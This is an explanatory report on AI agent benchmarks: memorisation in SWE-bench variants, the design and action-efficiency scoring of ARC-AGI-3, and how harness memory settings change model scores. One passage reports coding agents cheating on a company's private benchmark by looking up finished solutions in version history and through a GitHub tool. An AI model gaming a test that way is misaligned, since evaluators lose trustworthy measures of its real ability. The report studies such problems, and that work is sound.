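Not all of the loss reflects memorised answers. Knowing how Django names things is a skill, and an experienced programmer would slow down too if someone renamed everything in the project. Some new names may also be less helpful than the old ones.

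The newer tasks were meant to test whether the disguise itself made the work harder. GPT-5.4-mini's success rate did not change on them, which suggests that the disguise did not add difficulty and supports the team's explanation. But the model solved only 19 of the 110 tasks (17.3%). A loss in the same proportion as on Verified would have been four or five tasks, and chance could hide a difference that small, so the result does not rule out that the disguise made the work harder.

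### When new tasks are harder

GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of the Verified tasks and 17.3% of the newer ones. The newer tasks may be harder, so this gap does not prove that memory accounts for most of the model's performance. Even after the disguise removed familiar names, the model solved 35.6% of the Verified tasks, about twice its rate on the newer ones. The remaining difference could be due to harder tasks or to memorized information that the disguise did not remove, such as the logic of a fix.

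The same uncertainty affects a comparison in *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026), which cites success rates of about 77% on SWE-bench and 36% on SWE-bench-Live, a version that regularly adds new tasks. The two figures come from separate sources, and the comparison does not establish that the tasks are equally hard.

#### Matching difficulty

The easiest way to match the difficulty of hidden and visible tasks is to split one pool at random and hide half. The halves should be about equally hard, but they share the same shortcuts, as the CoinRun levels did.

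If the new tasks come from a different source, people can attempt both sets to compare their difficulty. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten people tried each puzzle, and the organisers kept only those that at least two people had solved. This shows that people can solve the puzzles, but closely matching the difficulty of two sets would also require similar success rates or solving times. Such testing is affordable for short puzzles but expensive for programming jobs that take an expert hours.

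#### Using tasks newer than the model

A task created after a model's release can't have been in its original training data. The 110 newer tasks that Chen and colleagues used come from SWE-rebench, which collects recent bug reports for this reason. SWE-rebench has to keep collecting them, because each set stops being new when developers train the next model. Few suitable tasks appear each month, so scores are imprecise, and changes in difficulty between months can look like changes in ability. The tasks may also come from projects whose older code was in the model's training data.

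#### Generating variants

Disguised versions of a task keep the original bug, so they control difficulty better than new tasks do, but researchers must check that each version is still fair. Chen and colleagues ran the projects' tests to confirm that working code still worked and the bug remained, and people inspected 100 examples of each kind of change. To limit the work involved, the team reordered and rewrote code only in the parts of each project that the original fix had touched.

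Running the agents also became more expensive, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash reading about 3.5 times as much text per task in the disguised projects. The variants preserve the logic of the original task, so an agent that remembers the idea behind a fix can still benefit.

#### Writing new tasks and keeping them private

SWE-Bench Pro shows how hard it is to replace a contaminated benchmark. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026 after finding fewer signs that models had memorised its tasks, and no case where a model reproduced a complete fix word for word. The best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the benchmark and withdrew its recommendation after *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

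The leading agents must have passed some of the broken tasks, because no agent could score much above 70% if all of those tasks were impossible. Some tests accepted incomplete fixes. On other tasks, an agent might have guessed or remembered a detail that the task description left out.

Lax tests also inflate scores on the older benchmark. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stronger tests to 251 of the 500 Verified tasks, and the success rates of the top five agents fell by an average of 14.56 points. The drop came from incorrect solutions that the original tests had accepted, and it would have happened even if no model had seen the tasks before.

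Newer benchmarks try to avoid both problems by having experts write the tasks. In a talk on *DeepSWE*, Shi (2026) presented 113 original programming tasks with no published solution to retrieve. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), engineers from the Toptal network designed, built and checked every task. Original tasks still need careful checking. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI used software to flag 286 suspicious tasks, then had five engineers review each one.

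Keeping the tasks private protects them for longer, but outsiders then can't find faulty tests or confirm the scores. Testing a commercial model also means sending the tasks to the company that runs it. ARC Prize therefore keeps two hidden sets of 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles each. It tests commercial models on one, accepting some risk of leakage, and reserves the other for final scoring in its competition.

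Keeping tasks secret before a test is not enough if the agent can look up the answers during it. The software company Superconductor built a benchmark from changes its engineers had made to its code. Rajendhran describes in *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench* how agents found the solutions in the project's version history and through a tool for accessing GitHub, where the finished changes were stored.

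## Testing an agent in an environment with unknown rules

Held-out tasks test whether an agent can do a familiar kind of work on new examples, but not whether it can learn a new kind of work. An airline agent given an unseen booking request doesn't have to work out what a booking is, what its tools do or what the customer wants. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games without instructions, tests adaptability by withholding this kind of information. Its design is based on a definition of intelligence that the AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019.

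### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet argued that skill is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can produce it with enough training data or hand-written rules. A system can become excellent at Go this way without getting any better at learning another game. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skill at unfamiliar tasks. ARC Prize, a foundation he helped start to run the ARC benchmarks, summarizes this as how quickly a system can learn new skills.

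The answer has to take account of what the system started with and how much practice it had. In simplified form, leaving out the weights Chollet gives to different tasks and levels of skill, his measure is

intelligence = average over tasks of [difficulty of generalizing / (prior knowledge + experience)]

Generalizing is difficult when the test situations differ greatly from those in training. Suppose two agents learn an unfamiliar booking system equally well, one after ten practice bookings and the other after 10,000. If they began with the same knowledge, the first is more intelligent by this measure. If developers had built the system's manual into the first agent, the comparison would be unfair.

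The main objection to Chollet's measure is that nobody can calculate it for a real agent. He defined its terms using the length of the shortest program that solves a task, which no general procedure can compute. For most language models, the training data is also secret, so even a rough estimate of their prior knowledge or experience is impossible.

Chollet responds by designing the test to control these quantities. The tasks should require only knowledge that nearly all people have from early childhood, such as that objects persist and can collide. Each task should also be new, so that earlier practice helps little. People and machines then start from roughly the same place, and the tester can compare how much each needs to learn. This works only while the tasks stay unfamiliar, and ARC Prize believes that the tasks in its first two benchmarks became familiar.

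An airline needs an agent that books flights correctly, however much training that took, so a buyer has a fair reason to measure skill as well. But skill at today's bookings is weak evidence of what the agent will do when the booking tool starts rejecting changes without explanation.

### From fixed puzzles to games without instructions

People take about 30 seconds to solve a puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and about five minutes to solve one in ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025). In both, the solver's only evidence is the worked examples. In ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released on March 25, 2026, the agent has to gather the evidence itself.

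The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how a game works. On each turn, the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours, or a short series of grids that shows something moving. It then chooses one action from a set that varies by game and may include up to five keys, an undo command and clicking on a cell. Nothing changes until the agent acts, so quick reactions don't help.

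The agent doesn't know what the keys do, which shapes are objects or how to win. At launch, the prompt told models they were playing a game and their goal was to win, but it didn't explain what counted as winning. An agent therefore has to try actions, work out their effects, guess the goal and then plan how to achieve it.

The designers limited the prior knowledge the games rely on, as Chollet's reply requires. The games can draw on objects, simple geometry, basic physics and the idea that some things pursue goals. They can't use letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things such as keys, or conventions such as green for "go". The designers checked that two games were different enough by looking for a single program that could solve both. If that program was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

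Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction that an agent pressing keys at random may occasionally complete. In a game called ls20, random play completes the first level once in 355 attempts. The designers accepted other levels only if random play won no more than once in 10,000 attempts. Later levels combine what the player has already learned, so an agent that completed the first level by luck is likely to get stuck.

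ARC Prize divides the games into three sets.

| Set | Games | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Shows people and developers what the games are like |
| Semi-private | 55 | Tests commercial models, with a small risk of leakage because the models run on their developers' servers |
| Fully private | 55 | Ranks entries in the annual competition |

The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics. This is meant to prevent the overfitting that ARC Prize found with the older puzzles. ARC Prize keeps public-set scores off its official leaderboard. To show that a high public score can mean little, it released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves.

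### Scoring by the number of actions

The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), compares the number of actions the agent takes on each level with a human baseline. Time, computing cost and reasoning between moves don't count. RHAE is a narrow version of Chollet's measure, because it includes the experience an agent needs inside the game but not the experience it had in training.

Suppose the human baseline for level *l* is *h* actions and the agent completes the level in *a* actions. *Schema* (2026), a paper on an agent that writes programs to describe unknown environments, gives the current formula. The score for the level is

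*S*ₗ = min(1.15, (*h* / *a*)²)

A level that the agent doesn't complete scores 0. For a game with *n* levels, the score is

game score = min(*C*, (1 × *S*₁ + 2 × *S*₂ + … + *n* × *S*ₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*))

Level 2 therefore counts twice as much as level 1, and level 6 counts six times as much. *C* is the share of the total weight held by completed levels, so efficient play on easy levels can't make up for a level the agent never finished. The final score is the average over all games.

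If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions and the agent needs 100, its efficiency is 10/100, or 0.1, which is squared to give a score of 1%. This example comes from the technical report, but it could not occur in an official test, because the report's rules stop an agent after five times the human number of actions. The agent would be stopped after 50 actions and score zero. An agent that finished on its fiftieth action would score 4%.

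Squaring also makes modest inefficiency look serious, as this table shows for a baseline of 10 actions.

| Agent's actions | Efficiency | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 111% | 115% (capped) |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 11 | 91% | 83% |
| 12 | 83% | 69% |
| 15 | 67% | 44% |
| 20 | 50% | 25% |
| 50 | 20% | 4% |

An agent that needs two extra moves loses almost a third of the points for the level, even though it has plainly learned the rules. ARC Prize chose squaring because it considered half marks too generous for an agent that takes twice as many actions as a person. The scores make sense only in light of that judgement about what to reward. A forum critic objects in *momom2's shortform* that the method penalises any result below the human level and gives no credit for exceeding it, which makes the scoring almost pass-or-fail.

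Very different agents can therefore get the same score. An agent could score 64% by completing every level of every game with 25% more actions than the baseline, or by playing as efficiently as the baseline but leaving harder levels unfinished. In a six-level game, completing the first five levels at baseline efficiency earns 15/21, or 71%, and completing the first three earns 29%.

### From below 1% to 81% in nine months

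ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private games with what it now calls the Standard harness. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, this setup carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. The launch scores below come from the technical report, the July score from Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026), the September score from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December scores from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

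| Month in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Grok 4.20 | 0.00% |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% |
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.26% |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

Under these weights, an agent that completed only the first level of every six-level game, at baseline efficiency, would score 4.8%, and one that completed the first two levels would score 14.3%. The launch models scored far below 4.8%, so in most games they either failed the introductory level or wasted many moves on it. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.78% is roughly the score of an agent that usually completes the introductory level but seldom gets much further.

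#### Changes to the scoring

The launch scores and the later ones may not use the same scale. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records two scoring changes on April 14. The human baseline for each level changed from the second-best person to the median person, and the maximum score for a level rose from 100% to 115%. The same update replaced some of the games with new versions.

Both scoring changes make high scores easier to reach. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that under the old cap, a single weak level pulled a test taker's score for a whole game below 100%. Suppose an agent completes the first five levels of a six-level game with at least 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and the sixth with 25% more. It would score 90% under the old cap, because nothing could offset the weak last level, and 100% under the new one, because the bonus from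 the first five levels makes up the difference.

The changes can't account for much of the rise, though. If the new baseline allowed twice as many actions as the old one, squaring would multiply a low score by at most four. The new baseline alone could raise the score from 0.37% to 7.78% only if it were more than four times as large as the old one. Zeng and colleagues give the best launch score as 0.51%, and rescoring might explain why their figure is higher than the technical report's. The best model scored below 1% by either figure. The later scores all date from after the changes, so comparisons between them aren't affected.

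#### Possible changes to the harness

The harness is harder to check. At launch, ARC Prize said its official tests used no harness, meaning no tools or strategies designed for these games. Some software still had to pass messages between the model and the game, and its prompt included the line, "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." That fits the later description of the Standard harness, since a model can keep notes by writing them in its reply.

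OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) supports the same reading for July. It contrasts the official harness with OpenAI's own, which retained the model's reasoning between moves. The official test seems to have discarded that reasoning throughout the year, but the descriptions are too brief to establish that nothing else changed. The comparison between July and September is therefore somewhat uncertain, since changing two settings was enough to triple OpenAI's scores.

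Scores also depend on how much a model reasons before each move. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning setting and 59.3%, 54.8% and 38.6% at the next three settings down. It scored 17.5% at the low setting, but 35.2% with reasoning switched off. The highest setting was also the cheapest, at $26,098 for the whole set, or about $475 per game. The run without reasoning cost $49,791. This may be because an agent that understands a game sooner makes fewer moves, and each move costs money.

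#### Whether the rise shows better adaptability

ARC Prize has noticed that leading models tend either to work out a game or to fail at it. Once they understand the mechanics, they generally need about as many actions as people do. If that holds for Astra in the Standard harness, it scored 62.7% rather than 100% mostly because it left levels unfinished. It may have failed many of those levels because it lost information. At the same reasoning setting, Astra scored 98.6% with the Provider Adapter, which also preserves its reasoning between moves.

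The other uncertainty is how the model was trained. The technical report warns that a developer could train a model on many similar games, and that no one could detect this from the action count. A common prompt and a ban on special tools prevent developers from adding strategies in the harness, but they don't show what is in the training data. Training on similar games is less useful for the private games because their mechanics are different, but a model could still learn general habits from it, such as testing every key once before doing anything else.

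The rise is strong evidence that current models can learn the rules of small, unfamiliar games by playing them, which the models of March 2026 almost entirely failed to do. It is much less certain how much of that ability would carry over to an unfamiliar office system. ARC Prize itself describes the games as tightly bounded, with fixed goals and deterministic mechanics, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. The games therefore don't test how an agent copes when its actions become less reliable partway through, as moves could in Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's grid game.

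### How GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules

In the Standard harness, only what a model writes in its reply carries over to the next move. Copying the whole screen would take 4,096 numbers, so a model has to select what to record. ARC Prize examined Astra's notes and found that it had created a shorthand for each game, something between algebra and computer code.

One game, s5i5, has coloured mechanisms that grow, shrink and rotate. Astra referred to each mechanism by the number of its colour and wrote its plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", meaning that it would extend mechanism 8 to length 3, pull mechanism 10 back to length 2, then shorten mechanism 8 to length 1. Another note listed where to click for each operation, such as "rotate=(49,18)" for the control that turned a mechanism. In another game, wa30, a single line recorded the turn number, the player's position and direction,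 and that the player was carrying nothing.

Notes like these form a small symbolic model of the game. They record which objects exist, their states and what each action does to them. Astra can use the notes to predict the result of a plan before using any actions on it. The Schema Network planned in a similar way in Breakout, but Astra had to decide for itself which groups of coloured cells were objects.

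Astra went further when it could run code. In PRO-LONG, a harness from an outside team that helped test ARC-AGI-3 early on, it built a small set of programs for each game. For tu93, a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and another to predict the patrols. A fourth compared its predictions with what appeared on the screen. The fourth program is the most relevant to adaptability, because an agent that compares predictions with results can find out that a rule is wrong. Many of the agents that accepted false tool results in earlier tests made no such check.

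The notes are good evidence that Astra represented the games as rules, but weaker evidence that this is why it scored so well. ARC Prize selected the examples and has seen similar, though less precise, notes from other models. Researchers could test this directly by altering one rule in the notes between moves. If Astra then acted on the false rule, that would show the notes were guiding its play. If it noticed that the rule conflicted with the screen and corrected it, that would show it could also revise its model.

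### The 2026 competition

Entries in ARC Prize's annual competition, by contrast, run without internet access, so they can't call commercial models such as GPT or Claude. Teams must also publish their code before they receive official private scores (ARC Prize, 2026).

The foundation announced the results on December 4, 2026. According to Faisal, Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25% on the private puzzles, up from the previous year's winning score of 24.03%. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports Chen's score and Grand Prize. Four teams passed 85%. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, ahead of Fields Model, but that track's $700,000 Grand Prize remains unclaimed.

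Tufa Labs had also won a preview contest for ARC-AGI-3 in August 2025, with a score of 12.58%. That system used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, and explored until it came across a winning sequence. The preview had only three hidden games, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another leading entry, whose agent learns a game by making a short series of moves to test a guess about the rules, then recording the result in files. These files contain confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts, and they remain available after the model's working memory fills up. The system does no further training on the test games. It uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters, which Frieder compressed so that it could play all the games in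 nine hours on a single graphics card. The system scored 75.56 on the leaderboard visible to entrants during the contest. This score isn't comparable to Tufa Labs' 72.56%, which comes from the final private ranking.

The competition results also don't show how these systems compare with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 81.2%, because the games were different and the competition systems had files and code that the Standard harness doesn't provide. Their designers built them for this benchmark. By Chollet's definition, part of such a system's skill belongs to its designers, who knew what sort of games to expect and decided how the agent should explore them. The technical report makes the same argument for keeping purpose-built systems off the official leaderboard.

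Memorising leaked games is unlikely to explain the competition score of 72.56%, because the final ranking uses games that ARC Prize doesn't send to commercial model developers, and entries run offline, where they can't look anything up. The score shows that a system prepared for the format can learn the rules of a new game within it. The ARC-AGI-2 result is weaker evidence that a system can handle novelty, because that benchmark's private puzzles resemble the public ones that teams could train on.

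### What ARC-AGI-4 is meant to test

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas as well as known ones. Case and Danger likewise describe the benchmark's subject as open-ended innovation in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. In its analysis of Astra, ARC Prize says it is also considering how to test whether AI systems can improve themselves.

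Tasks that ask an agent to invent something will be harder to score than games. Every ARC-AGI-3 level has a winning state that a program can recognise and a human baseline for the number of actions needed to reach it. An open-ended task may have many good answers, including some its designers never thought of, so the organisers will need another way to judge which answers are new and how good they are.

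## How the software around the model changes the result

At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 98.6% in another. The model and the games were the same in both, so most of the 36-point gap must come from the software that decides what the model remembers between moves. Mahmud and colleagues had already found that the harness affects which coding agents look robust, but on ARC-AGI-3 the effect is much larger and its cause is easier to trace.

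### What the model forgot between moves

GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games, which puzzled OpenAI because the model had beaten Pokémon FireRed in a different harness. In July 2026, the company traced the low score to the official harness. Records of the model's play showed that the harness was removing information in two ways.

The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and guesses behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only about 42 screens fit within the limit. An agent could test a key early in a game and lose the result before needing it.

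OpenAI then ran Sol with two settings used in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation. The other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text, mainly because it no longer had to reinterpret the game before each move. Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness.

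OpenAI reports only the combined result, so the effect of each setting alone is unknown. The company also had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of later models found gaps at least as large.

### Two scores for the same model

ARC Prize now tests models in a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which preserves their reasoning between requests and uses compaction. The GPT-6 Astra scores below come from ARC Prize, and those for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon come from Faisal. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) also reported GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% score on ARC-AGI-3 in November.

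| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Relative drop without the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 30% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 49% |

The GPT-6 Astra row compares the best score in each harness, but those scores came from different reasoning settings. Astra scored 99.9% at the "high" setting, and at that same setting it scored only 54.8% in the Standard harness.

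Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning off, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. Memory might also explain why Astra did worse in the Standard harness at the low reasoning setting (17.5%) than with reasoning off (35.2%). With reasoning off, anything the model works out has to appear in its reply, which the harness keeps. At the low setting, some of that work may move into the private reasoning, which the harness discards. In the Provider Adapter, Astra scored slightly higher at the low setting (98.0%) than with reasoning off (96.7%). ARC Prize doesn't offer this explanation, and testing it would require comparing the model's replies at each setting.

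The adapter scores are now too close to 100% to separate the leading models. GPT-6.2 Astra is 20.5 points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon in the Standard harness but only 2.5 points ahead with the adapter. The Standard harness still separates them, although it partly measures how well a model takes notes.

### Schema: writing the rules as a program

Some harnesses go further and organise how the model learns. Schema, by Zeng and colleagues, has the model write its understanding of a game as a program. The program takes the current screen *o*, an action *a* and a record *z* of anything the screen doesn't show, and predicts the next screen and the next record:

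(predicted *o*ₜ₊₁, *z*ₜ₊₁) = *P*(*z*ₜ, *o*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

The harness replays every past move through the program and lists the wrong predictions. In one level of ls20, the program predicted that a key would stay orange, but it turned blue. The program predicted the other 138 of 139 moves correctly. The model added the missing rule, and the revised program predicted all 139 correctly.

The model can then search for a solution inside the program without using any moves in the real game. In this level, the search found a 15-move plan after examining 795 different situations. The harness carries out a plan one move at a time and cancels the rest as soon as a prediction fails.

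On the public games, *Schema* reports a score of 99.2% with Claude Fable 5, compared with 58.7% for the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness. Claude Code also lets the model keep notes and run code, so memory and tools alone don't explain the difference. Across four combinations of model and reasoning setting, scores ranged from 1.2% to 20.2% in the official harness, 45.4% to 62.3% in the programming harnesses, and 86.1% to 99.2% in Schema.

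The team also tested Claude Opus 4.8 with one part of Schema removed at a time, on the ten games that take people the most moves.

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No check against past moves | 62.3% |
| No search inside the program | 59.2% |
| Written notes instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No check while carrying out a plan | 52.4% |

Ten games are too few to rank the middle three rows, but removing the check during a plan hurt performance the most. In one level, the agent assumed it could reuse a refuelling station that worked only once. It made 42 more moves after the first wrong prediction and ran out of energy. Agents in the tool-failure tests made a similar mistake when they kept building on an implausible result.

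Schema also helped outside ARC-AGI-3. On DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, GPT-6 Astra at medium reasoning won 19 of the 21 public games with Schema and 11 with the basic harness. At maximum reasoning the gap was smaller, 21 wins against 19. In MazeBench, a large puzzle world, Astra had collected 30 gems after 20,673 actions with Schema and 23 with Codex. These results make it unlikely that Schema relies on tricks specific to ARC-AGI-3. But all three benchmarks are games, and their rules are easier to write as a program than the behavior of an airline's customers.

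### NVIDIA's AVO and the 30% comparison

NVIDIA built AVO (Agentic Variation Operators) to speed up code for its graphics processors. In one seven-day run, AVO tried more than 500 ideas and produced 40 versions of a program. It has a memory that carries earlier results and conclusions forward, and a supervisor that redirects the agent when it stops making progress. For ARC-AGI-3, NVIDIA kept the agent but changed its tools and how it received feedback. With Claude Opus 5, AVO completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games in 6,624 actions and scored 100%.

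NVIDIA's announcement describes this as a rise "from a 30% model baseline to 100%". The 30% comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), which reports 30.16% at the high reasoning setting. That score was on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize designed to be harder than the public ones AVO played. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones in the same official harness. NVIDIA also used a different reasoning setting, and later in the post it warns against treating the two figures as a measure of AVO's contribution. NVIDIA doesn't give the right baseline, which would be Opus 5 on the public games in a plain harness, at the same reasoning setting as the AVO run.

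It is also unclear which parts of AVO mattered. VISTA, another harness whose interface ideas NVIDIA borrowed, completed the same 183 levels with Opus 5 in 7,542 actions. AVO used 12% fewer actions, but the two systems differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to AVO's memory or supervisor. Opus 5 may also have been familiar with the games, which would have helped both systems. *Schema* lists May 2026 as the end of the model's training data, about two months after the public games came out. The models in the main Schema test had earlier cutoffs, in January and February.

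Adding features to a harness doesn't always help. Karten's *Continual Harness* compared two harnesses using the same model and interface to the public games. The Continual Harness, which improves itself as it plays, scored 20.54% and cost $774. Hermes, which could run code, store files, keep memories and search past sessions, scored 8.25% and cost $5,674.

### Harnesses that work on one new game and fail on another

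A harness can also help on some games and do nothing on others. Before launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses using only three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. It then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. In a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with the Duke harness. In BP35, it scored 0.0% both with and without the harness.

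*ARC-AGI-3* concludes from this that the model could read the grids and use the controls, since its score rose from zero to 97.1% with the right strategy. TR87 alone is good evidence for that. The paper also concludes that gains from custom harnesses don't carry over to unseen games, but the figures support a weaker claim. The benefit carried over to TR87, which was not among the three games the researchers had worked with, but not to another new game. The report doesn't give the full results that would show which outcome was more common.

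The December competition results suggest that purpose-built systems can now do well on many unseen games. But the high scores of Tufa Labs' and Frieder's systems don't show how much the harness contributed, because both systems came months after Opus 4.6, and one of Frieder's selected entries switched to specially trained model weights after six hours of play. Frieder credits many design and training choices rather than any single component. The competition used only ARC-AGI-3 games, so it can't show whether such systems would help with a different kind of task.

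### The dispute over which harness is fair

OpenAI argues that a test should use the settings people get in real products. It trains its models to keep their reasoning during a task, and ChatGPT and Codex both preserve it. If a harness deletes that reasoning, it tests the model in a condition few users would encounter. OpenAI says low benchmark scores have surprised it before, and that it then found the tester's harness was dropping reasoning messages.

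ARC Prize replies that a common, minimal harness is the only way to compare models from different companies on equal terms. The Standard harness supplies everything needed to solve each game and lets the model decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to succeed under those conditions. A custom harness can also introduce human insight into the test.

These arguments partly address different issues. Keeping a model's reasoning gives it no information about ARC-AGI-3, so the worry about human insight hardly applies to OpenAI's two settings. It applies much more to a harness with strategies written for these games. However, a common harness may still favor some models. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features available for Claude. If it had, the same rules would have put OpenAI's models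 at a greater disadvantage.

#### Chollet's line between general and specific preparation

The ARC-AGI-3 technical report, from the foundation Chollet co-founded, bases its rule on his 2019 paper's idea of developer-aware generalization, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have met before. The official leaderboard is therefore limited to systems available through a general-purpose interface and not specially prepared for ARC-AGI-3. The report rules out training on imitations of the benchmark's games, giving the agent strategies for the benchmark, and even choosing the agent's tools by hand to suit it.

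By this standard, retained reasoning and compaction are general settings, because OpenAI already used both in its products for unrelated work. An instruction such as "try each key once, then look for a shape that matches the target" would be specific to the benchmark. The technical report also predicts that general ideas will move from outside harnesses into the models. Its example is step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way to prompt GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1.

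Schema and AVO are harder to classify as general or specialized. AVO's core came from work on graphics processors, but NVIDIA took parts of its game interface from a system already tested on ARC-AGI-3. Schema works on other benchmarks, but its method of predicting and searching suits games in which the same action always has the same result. A practical test is to turn a feature on for tasks its designers did not have in mind and see whether it still helps.

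Since September, ARC Prize has reported both scores, clearly labelled. This is sensible because the Standard harness is better for comparing how models perform with the same minimal support, while the Provider Adapter is closer to what a customer would use. Adapter scores are not directly comparable across companies, because they also reflect each company's memory features.

### Is a large loss from a changed memory setup brittleness?

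There is a reasonable case for calling this sensitivity to the harness brittleness. Changing the harness leaves the games, their rules and the available actions the same. An airline would call its agent brittle if the agent's success rate fell by a third after an update to the conversation software. The launch prompt also stated that a model's whole reply would carry over to the next turn, so a model could write down anything it needed, just as a person who knew they would forget their thoughts after every move could keep a notebook. Good play is possible in the Standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2%.

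One argument against is that the change is larger than a paraphrase, which leaves the agent with all its information. The Standard harness deletes some of that information after every move. This is closer to the tests that remove facts from a task, where scores drop partly because the task is harder. The harness is also part of the agent, so replacing it produces a different agent. Comparing the two scores may therefore mean comparing a well-built agent with a poorly built one, rather than one agent before and after a change to its task.

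The second view fits the whole gap between the two harnesses better, but part of that gap may still be brittleness. If a model could have saved the necessary information and didn't, it failed to adapt to its situation. Models were told in the launch prompt that their replies would carry over, but not that their reasoning would be lost. A tester could rerun the Standard harness with a warning that private reasoning disappears after each move. Any improvement would show how much of the loss came from poor note-taking. In the ToolMaze tests, a similar warning helped agents recover from many tool failures.

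A cleaner test of brittleness would keep all the information and change only its form. For example, the harness could store the history in a file that the model can open, or present the same notes in a different order. A large drop in score after such a change would be much harder to blame on missing information.

### What a report of an agent's score should state

The ARC-AGI-3 results show which details, besides the model's name and the percentage, can change what an agent's score means.

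| Detail to report | Example of its effect |
|---|---|
| Model version and reasoning setting | GPT-6 Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7% in the Standard harness, depending on the setting |
| What the harness keeps between steps, and how it shortens long histories | Two memory settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% |
| Tools available to the agent | Claude Fable 5 scored about 20% on the public games without tools and 58.7% in Claude Code |
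| Which tasks, and whether the harness's designers had seen them | AVO's 100% and the 30% often set beside it come from different sets of games |
| Limits on actions, and total cost | Hermes could take up to 10,000 actions, while official tests stop at five times the human number per level |
| Number of attempts, and how the team chose the final score | An early Schema result kept the better of two attempts on weak games |
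| Who ran the test | Schema's July scores were its developers' own |

Zeng and colleagues disclosed how they obtained the early Schema result. They ran every game with one model, reran those scoring below 80 with a stronger model or at a higher reasoning setting, and kept the higher score. This produced a score of 98.98% with Claude models. The later score of 99.2% is easier to interpret because it used Claude Fable 5 alone.

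Reporting scores without naming the harness has already caused confusion. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement over Sol.

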